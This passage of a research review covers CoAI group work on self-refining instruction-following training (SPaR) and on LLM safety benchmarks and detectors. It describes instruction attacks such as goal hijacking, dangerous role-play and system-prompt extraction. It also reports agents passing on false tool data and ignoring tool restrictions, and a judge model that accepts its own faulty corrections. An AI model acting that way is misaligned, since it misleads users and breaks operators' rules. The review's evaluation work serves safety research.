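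Two copies of the same model then work together, one as an actor and the other as a refiner. The actor answers a prompt several times. The refiner judges five times whether each answer follows the instructions, takes the majority verdict, and gives its reasons. When an answer fails, the refiner starts a tree search with that answer at the root. It writes several corrections, each on its own branch, and judges them. If none passes, it keeps correcting the corrections until one passes or the search reaches its limit. In the experiments, searches covered 3.7 nodes on average.

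Cheng and colleagues call the failed answer and its successful correction a refinement pair. The actor trains on about 5,000 of these pairs with DPO. The refiner trains on its own successful corrections and on judgements that agreed with the majority. Both then start another round with new prompts.

After three rounds, Llama 3 8B's IFEval score rose from 77.9 to 81.8, just above GPT-4 Turbo's 81.3. GLM-4-9B's rose from 74.2 to 79.1. Each figure is the average of four versions of the score, two of which are "loose" and ignore extras such as an introductory line. Llama 3 8B gained 7.4 points on the strict prompt-level score but only 2.3 on the loose one, so part of its improvement may come from cleaner formatting. Llama's average score on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding did not fall.

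The rival methods Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding, which use independently written answers, scored 79.3 and 79.9. SELF, which trains on corrected answers without pairing them with the failures, scored 80.4.

Ablations support the main idea. The strict prompt-level score fell by 2.6 points without refinement, 2.0 without tree search, and 0.9 without repeated rounds. The search can also improve answers after training. When the finished 8B system used the search to correct its answers before giving them, its average rose to 83.7, though each answer required more computing.

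### How far the model improves itself

AutoDetect uses GPT-4 to write the questions, supply the answers and grade the results, so it is not self-improvement. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes less effective once the target model is as good as the model testing it. A model that tested itself might also overrate its own answers, which is known as self-evaluation bias.

SPaR depends less on a stronger model, but its smaller versions still started with training data from GPT-4o-Mini. That model generated 8,000 answers to train the first actor, and the judgements and corrections to train the first refiner. The scores after each stage help separate GPT-4o-Mini's contribution from that of the later rounds. FollowBench, the second test here, has more subjective requirements, such as style, and relies partly on an LLM judge.

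| Model and test | Original | After GPT-4o-Mini's examples | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, IFEval | 77.9 | 78.0 | 81.8 |
| GLM-4-9B, IFEval | 74.2 | 74.7 | 79.1 |
| Mistral 7B, IFEval | 57.5 | 65.8 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, FollowBench | 63.5 | 66.8 | 68.8 |
| GLM-4-9B, FollowBench | 70.6 | 69.5 | 72.0 |
| Mistral 7B, FollowBench | 60.4 | 62.9 | 64.7 |

On IFEval, nearly all of the gain for Llama 3 8B and GLM-4-9B came from the later rounds, while Mistral 7B got almost half of its gain from GPT-4o-Mini's examples. On FollowBench, those examples accounted for more than half of the gain for both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Even in the later rounds, the refiner used skills it had first learned from GPT-4o-Mini.

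The results for Llama 3 70B are better evidence of self-improvement. Cheng and colleagues used the model as both actor and refiner, without any of GPT-4o-Mini's examples, and its scores still rose from 83.4 to 86.1 on IFEval and from 70.8 to 74.3 on FollowBench.

They also report that the 8B refiner became a more accurate judge than its teacher, GPT-4o-Mini. On LLMBar, which tests whether models can recognise answers that follow instructions, the refiner was right 68.3% of the time and GPT-4o-Mini 67.4%. The refiner's lead comes from deliberately misleading examples; on natural ones, it scored 70.5% and GPT-4o-Mini 74.5%.

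The refiner was less reliable when judging its own corrections. In a test on 200 failed answers, it accepted 90.5% of the corrections it had made, while GPT-4o accepted 79.0% of the same corrections. The refiner therefore accepted at least 23 corrections that GPT-4o rejected, about one in eight of those it accepted. During training, corrections like these would become preferred answers.

The cause seems to be the search more than general leniency. When the refiner made only one attempt at each correction, it accepted 65.0% and GPT-4o accepted 69.5%, so the refiner was stricter. It also came within 2.5 points of GPT-4o when it rated corrections by earlier versions of itself. A tree search continues until the refiner accepts a correction, which favours corrections with faults that the refiner misses. Searching for longer would not fix this and might make it worse. The problem doesn't affect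 the IFEval gains, because a program checks those answers.

### What the methods save

Neither method needs people to write test questions, answer them or compare the results, but both use a lot of computing. With AutoDetect's settings, each test point produces 15 questions. Writing, answering and scoring them takes roughly 40 calls to GPT-4, not counting those made by the Assessor and Examiner.

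SPaR replaces most of those calls with computation by the model being trained, which answers each prompt several times, votes on the results and searches for corrections. Cheng and colleagues ran all the experiments on eight A100 GPUs, at most an eighth of what Zhipu needed for PPO, though most of the SPaR models were also much smaller. As with BPO, Zhipu paid for the computing and API calls.

### Can models judge whether an instruction was followed?

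The quality of SPaR's training signal depends on its refiner. If the refiner overlooks an instruction that the actor's answer violates, that failure never becomes a training example. If it overlooks a violation in a corrected answer, the actor is trained to prefer a faulty answer.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judges on this skill. The team, from CoAI and Zhipu, included Huang but not Cheng. They collected 842 instructions and 6,011 answers, and people or checking programs decided whether each answer met each requirement. One answer ranked above another only if it met every requirement that the other did and at least one more. The judges had to reproduce these rankings and were scored by Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

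Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, scored 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people. Zhipu's GLM-4.6 scored 0.422. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of SPaR's smaller refiners but lacks their special training, scored 0.089. General-purpose models were much worse at noticing that an answer failed a requirement than at confirming that it met one, and missed failures are the more damaging error for SPaR. Answers from stronger models were also harder to judge.

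Majority voting, which SPaR uses, helped a little. GLM-4.6 improved to 0.484 with five votes, and adding more votes didn't improve it further. Wen and colleagues also found that recent models score near the maximum on the original LLMBar, which asks for the better of two answers. SPaR used a harder yes-or-no version, but a good result on LLMBar is still weak evidence that a judge can rank several similar answers.

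Much the same team had already trained a specialised judge in *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on critiques by DeepSeek-R1, after filtering out unreliable ones and using Python scripts to correct mistakes about length. Across four tests, the judge was slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro at detecting whether requirements had been met.

Their experiments also support SPaR's main idea. They built pairs of critiques that differed only where one contained a wrong judgement, and cited SPaR as one reason for this design. Training the judge on these preference pairs raised its score on one test from 0.815 to 0.861, while training on ordinary DPO pairs lowered it to 0.797.

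When Wen and colleagues used the judge to train other models, however, reinforcement learning worked better than DPO. On SysBench, a test of following a developer's standing instructions, Qwen2.5 7B met 60.3% of requirements before training, 67.4% after DPO and 81.2% after GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. But the DPO pairs in this experiment were the best and worst of ten independent answers, the practice SPaR was designed to replace, so the result doesn't show how GRPO would compare with DPO on refinement pairs.

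### Where IFEval stands in 2026

SPaR's IFEval score of 81.8 is no longer impressive. Liquid AI reports 86.2 for a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, using the same average of strict and loose scores. By November 2026, the score tracker LLM Reference listed 96.7 for Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B. Among larger models, Alibaba Cloud lists 94.8 for GPT-5.2 and 90.9 for Claude 4.5 Opus, so IFEval now barely distinguishes the best systems.

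It is also easy to satisfy without being useful. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for a story that uses the letter "i" no more than twice. The program counts the letter but doesn't check for a story, so a single-letter answer passes.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, which tests whether models' skill at following instructions generalizes to unfamiliar constraints. The paper found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints. In Alibaba Cloud's comparison, GPT-5.2 drops to 75.4 on IFBench and Claude 4.5 Opus to 58.0. SPaR predates IFBench and was not tested on it, so it is unclear how well its gains would carry over.

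Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found in *LIFT* that training on requirements a program can check often led models to satisfy the requirements at the expense of the task. Their benchmark has models write whole documents and scores the content as well. When each requirement applied to a particular section, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 averaged 0.86. On separate tasks without an outline, where every requirement applied to the whole document, they averaged 0.71 and 0.60, and none of the 17 models scored above 0.85. Scoring the content requires an LLM judge, though, and the one used in *LIFT* achieved an F1 score of 0.73 against human annotators, where 1 would be a perfect match.

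## The CoAI group's safety tests and defences

The CoAI group was using an LLM to judge whether chatbots' answers were safe, months before Cheng and colleagues used LLM judges to compare answers to rewritten prompts. In April 2023, Sun, Zhang and colleagues published results for 15 models in *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*. Cheng was the fourth of the five authors and Huang the last.

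### The 2023 safety assessment

The test has 8,881 handwritten prompts. Of these, 6,087 cover eight ordinary risks: insults, discrimination, crime, sensitive topics, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics. The other 2,794 are six kinds of adversarial instructions, which Sun and colleagues call instruction attacks. In goal hijacking, for example, the user adds an instruction meant to make the model drop the original question and repeat something false. Other attacks ask the model to play a dangerous character, or hide a prejudiced assumption in an innocent-looking question. Crowd workers wrote the prompts and earned double for each one that triggered a safety problem.

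A model's score in each category is the percentage of its responses that the judge considers safe. The overall score is the average of the 14 categories. ChatGLM-130B averaged 98.97 on the eight ordinary risks and 94.18 on the six kinds of attack, so its overall score is

$$\frac{8 \times 98.97 + 6 \times 94.18}{14} \approx 96.9$$

Every category counts equally, so the 162 prompts that try to extract a system's hidden instructions matter as much as the 1,070 on ethics.

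The leaderboard in the paper ranks 12 models, including these:

| Rank | Model | Ordinary risks | Instruction attacks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ChatGPT | 98.58 | 98.09 | 98.37 |
| 2 | ChatGLM-130B | 98.97 | 94.18 | 96.91 |
| 3 | ChatGLM-6B | 98.78 | 94.20 | 96.81 |
| 4 | MiniChat | 97.07 | 85.65 | 92.18 |
| 6 | text-davinci-003 | 85.47 | 83.83 | 84.76 |
| 7 | text-davinci-002 | 56.91 | 63.87 | 59.89 |
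| 12 | BLOOM | 36.24 | 48.88 | 41.65 |

Both ChatGLM models did slightly better than ChatGPT on ordinary risks, but not on the attacks. ChatGPT's biggest advantage was in goal hijacking, where it scored more than 20 points above the next-best model.

On Sun and colleagues' leaderboard, the top six models scored lower on attacks than on ordinary risks, but the bottom six scored higher. This contradicts their conclusion that every model scored lower on attacks. The bottom six were already giving unsafe answers to ordinary prompts, so the attacks had little safety training to overcome. Some may also have followed instructions too poorly to carry out harmful ones.

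### Who judged, and who was ranked

Sun and colleagues used OpenAI's InstructGPT as the judge because ChatGPT sometimes refused to handle unsafe material. They gave it each prompt and response as a conversation between two people, then asked it a question suited to the category. A program determined the verdict by checking whether InstructGPT's reply contained the word "no".

This method takes little computation but is fragile. The paper's example questions include "Is it safe?" and "Does it violate any laws or regulations?", and "no" signals danger in answer to the first but safety in answer to the second. A longer reply could also contain the word somewhere other than in the verdict. Sun and colleagues did not report how often the judge agreed with people.

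The group's later research gives further reason for caution. In *InstructSafety*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested text-davinci-003, a version of InstructGPT, on HateCheck, a test for hate-speech detectors. It labelled all the hateful sentences correctly, but only 23.6% of the harmless ones. The judge can't have been that strict in the safety assessment, where it passed 98% of ChatGPT's responses. Its strictness evidently depended heavily on the task and the wording of the question.

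The ranking also involved a conflict of interest. CoAI developed MiniChat with the company 聆心智能, and the ChatGLM models came from its partners at KEG and Zhipu. However, CoAI did not rank itself first, and another of its models, OPD, came tenth. The group published about a quarter of the prompts, so outsiders can repeat part of the test. Keeping the rest private makes it harder for other developers to train on the answers, but outsiders can't check whether CoAI kept those prompts out of its own training data.

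Sun and colleagues also released SafetyPrompts, a library of 100,000 prompts for testing and training models. They gave GPT-3.5 three handwritten examples at a time and asked it to write more, then collected its answers to the new prompts. The library covers 13 of the 14 categories because they withheld the sensitive topics. They estimated that about 1.6% of ChatGPT's responses were unsafe. At that rate, training a model on the whole library would include about 1,600 unsafe answers.

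### Training better detectors

Cheng's earlier work with the group shows that safety is hard to judge because a reply that looks harmless alone can be unsafe in context. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) divides these replies into six types, including overlooking a user's risk of suicide and agreeing with a hateful remark. Its DiaSafety dataset has about 11,000 labelled exchanges covering five of the six types. Annotators first read each reply alone to confirm that it looked harmless, and then read it in context.

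The InstructSafety detector could also name the problem, identify the people under attack and explain its decision. An early version classified "His teacher is a woman" as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues suspected this was because certain groups often appeared in abusive sentences in the training data, so they added about 3,400 harmless descriptions of people from 24 groups. The largest finished model classified 96.3% of HateCheck correctly, compared with 90.0% for gpt-3.5-turbo and 76.6% for Perspective API, a widely used free filter.

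People also disagree about what counts as unsafe. In *ShieldLM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 14,387 responses as safe, unsafe or controversial. For each controversial response, the annotators wrote a strict rule that would make it unsafe and a loose rule that would make it safe. Developers can therefore give the ShieldLM detector their own rules. On the group's test set, ShieldLM agreed with human labels 89.3% of the time and GPT-4 79.2%. On DiaSafety, the figures were only 71.6% and 67.8%, so replies whose safety depends on context were still difficult to judge.

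Zhang and colleagues then collected ChatGLM3-6B's responses to 420 adversarial prompts. People judged 90.2% of the responses safe under the loose rules and 74.3% of the same responses safe under the strict ones. ShieldLM's estimates were 88.8% and 78.1%, while GPT-4's were too high, at 97.6% and 86.4%. The 16-point difference between the human scores is larger than the gap between first and fourth place in the 2023 ranking, so a safety score is hard to interpret without knowing the rules used.

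### Multiple-choice tests and the GLM models

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) avoided unreliable judges in *SafetyBench* by writing and collecting 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, each with one correct answer. Cheng was not an author, but Huang, Jie Tang and Xiao Liu were. The questions cover seven kinds of risk but leave out sensitive topics, because the correct answer to a political question might differ between Chinese and English contexts.

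GPT-4 correctly answered 89.7% of a Chinese subset of 2,100 questions, ChatGLM2 86.8% and Baidu's ErnieBot 79.0%. To test whether models that choose safe answers also give them, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 70 difficult questions as ordinary requests and checked six models' responses by hand. Models that did better on the questions also gave safer responses, with a correlation of 0.91 for open-ended requests. But six models is a small sample, and a model's two scores could differ widely. Baichuan-chat-13B chose the right option only 22.9% of the time but responded safely to 75.7% of the open-ended requests.

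The opposite error is more worrying, because a model could answer a safety question correctly and still help with a harmful request. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) therefore treats SafetyBench as a complement to adversarial tests, which check whether a model's behaviour is consistent with such answers.

Zhipu has used SafetyBench for at least two generations of its models. Zeng and colleagues tested GLM-4 on the Chinese subset and found it comparable to Claude 3 Opus and slightly behind the GPT-4 models, especially on physical health. A year later, *GLM-4.5* (2025) reported 89.87 for the new model, against 90.48 for Kimi-K2 and 89.71 for GPT-4.1. The original GPT-4 had already scored about 89 in 2023, so SafetyBench probably no longer separates the leading models. It is also a limited safety test for GLM-4.5, which Zhipu designed to act as an agent that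 carries out tasks with tools.

Results from Chinese benchmarks outside CoAI are less reassuring. In *CHiSafetyBench*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) combined multiple-choice questions with risky requests that a model should refuse, covering 31 categories. They checked their automatic scoring against human evaluation and found considerable room for improvement in every model. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) used the benchmark to compare DeepSeek's models with ten others, including ChatGLM3-6B. CHiSafetyBench's risk areas include commercial violations and "violation of values", which the CoAI tests do not treat as separate categories.

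*ChineseSafe* (2024) tested 26 models on a dataset of 205,034 examples that follows content moderation on the Chinese internet. The models did poorly on physical and mental health, the two categories in which GLM-4.5 scored highest on SafetyBench. The two tests used different models and questions, so the results don't contradict each other. But a high SafetyBench score on health is weak evidence that a model is safe for someone who is ill or in distress.

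### Unsafe answers about long documents

Most of these tests use short prompts. The group's main test with long prompts is *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which Cheng worked on as a joint first author while an intern at Zhipu. Crowd workers found web documents on risky subjects and wrote instructions that might lead a model to misuse the documents, producing 1,543 test cases averaging 5,424 words. Each model responded to each case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and passed only if both responses were safe.

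| Model | Safe with the instruction alone (%) | Safe with the document (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 62.0 | 27.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 55.6 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 13.4 |

GLM-4-Plus came last among the eight closed models, so the group's ties to Zhipu did not produce a flattering result here.

The scoring rule exaggerates the effect of the documents, because a model had to respond safely twice with a document but only once without. But the rule can't easily explain the whole drop. If GLM-4-Plus had a 62.0% chance of responding safely each time, and the two responses were independent, it would pass about 38% of the time, but it passed only 27.5%. In a separate experiment with four models, documents related to the instruction led to more unsafe responses than unrelated documents of the same length.

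Lu and colleagues also improved the judge by splitting its task among three copies of GPT-4o mini. The first lists the risks in the instruction, the second summarizes the document, and the third uses both outputs to reach a verdict. This method agreed with human labels on 92% of 500 responses, compared with 86% for a single copy.

*LongSafety* (2024), an unconnected paper of the same name by other researchers, describes a related problem in training. Combining short safety examples with ordinary long-document data was not enough to make models safe with long documents, because the safety examples themselves needed to be long.

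### Agents, and the limits of a warning

An agent can cause harm without writing anything offensive. In one case from Agent-SafetyBench, a user asks for the current infection rate. One tool returns a figure of 50%, and another would show that this figure is false. The agent never uses the second tool and tells the user the rate is 50%.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024) built 349 simulated environments and 2,000 test cases for *Agent-SafetyBench* and used them to test 16 models. On average, the models were safe in 68.4% of text-only cases but in 30.4% of those that involved an environment. GLM-4-9B scored 36.5% overall, slightly above the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

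The best-known finding is that no agent scored above 60%. Claude 3 Opus came first with 59.8%, four safe verdicts short of 60%. GPT-4o had agreed with human labels on only 75.5% of a sample of 200 interactions, so Zhang and colleagues labelled 4,000 others by hand and trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on them. The new judge reached 91.5% on the same sample, which is not accurate enough to make such a small difference meaningful. The broader finding, that agents often acted unsafely, doesn't depend on whether the best one scored above 60%.

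They also tested a simple defence, warning the agent in its prompt. One version listed ten common failures, such as guessing missing information or trusting a tool's results without checking them. A longer version added explanations and examples. The warnings helped stronger models such as GPT-4o somewhat, but did little for weaker ones such as Qwen2.5 7B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4% without a warning and stayed below 70% even with the longer one. Zhang and colleagues concluded that changing the prompt was not enough, and suggested fine-tuning. As with BPO, changing the prompt has limits, because a model reminded to check for danger must still be able to recognise it.

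Agent-SafetyBench was still influential in 2026. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists it as having the most test cases of any safety benchmark in its survey. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) criticises it for relying too heavily on tool results that a language model or the test's designers supplied in advance. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) contrasts Agent-SafetyBench's simulated Python environments with tests on software that companies use to run agents. The latter two papers introduce rival benchmarks, but their criticism is reasonable, since real tools can behave in ways that a simulation does not cover.

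*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which includes Zhipu's GLM-5.1 among its models, avoids the problem of unreliable judges in another way, by checking the results of each case with rules written for that case. This works when an unsafe action leaves a clear trace, but is less useful for deciding whether advice is harmful.

### Huang's public position

Huang has taken part in international discussions of AI but has made few personal statements about safety. *Minlie Huang*, a profile on the Singapore Conference on AI website, lists Huang as a contributor in April 2025. It describes research on language understanding and dialogue, and contains no opinions on risk or regulation.

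In the 2023 assessment, Huang and co-authors called "comprehensive and continuous monitoring" of language models essential and invited other developers to join their tests. The ShieldLM paper names manipulation and power seeking as less explored risks that the group planned to address. This suggests an interest in risks beyond offensive or illegal content, although the paper has eleven authors and does not establish Huang's own priorities. SafetyBench, LongSafety and Agent-SafetyBench have no category for power seeking.

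### Where the safety research meets Cheng's methods

Cheng's alignment research and CoAI's safety research both depend on LLM judges, but they differ in their use of human labels. CoAI's safety researchers paid people to label thousands of examples, and the trained detectors for ShieldLM and Agent-SafetyBench clearly beat GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Cheng's alignment methods were designed to avoid this expense. Judging safety is a different task from choosing the more helpful answer, so the error rates from the safety tests don't apply to Cheng's work. But they are still a good reason to check an LLM judge against people before trusting it. Cheng and colleagues did this for AutoDetect but not for BPO.

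AutoDetect red-teams models on ordinary tasks, using GPT-4 for the job that crowd workers did in the 2023 assessment. It does not cover safety, so its success at finding wrong answers to geometry problems is not evidence that it would find dangerous advice.

Zhipu's safety training resembles SPaR in that both learn from corrected failures. Zeng and colleagues collected harmful answers from GLM-4, had people improve them, and used the results for further alignment. In SPaR, the model makes the corrections itself.

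SPaR's goal of following every instruction can conflict with safety. Several of the 2023 attacks work because a model is too obedient, and Sun and colleagues warned that a model playing a dangerous character may be "overly faithful to the given instructions". Another CoAI defence, goal prioritization, tells the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness. SPaR's main tests measured instruction following and general ability, so they don't show whether its models became more likely to obey harmful requests.

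Better instruction following can also make a model safer. One failure in Agent-SafetyBench is ignoring a known restriction, such as a rule about who may use a tool. On average, the 16 agents were safe in only 28.3% of those cases. Training like SPaR's might help here, if the model also learns which instructions to refuse.
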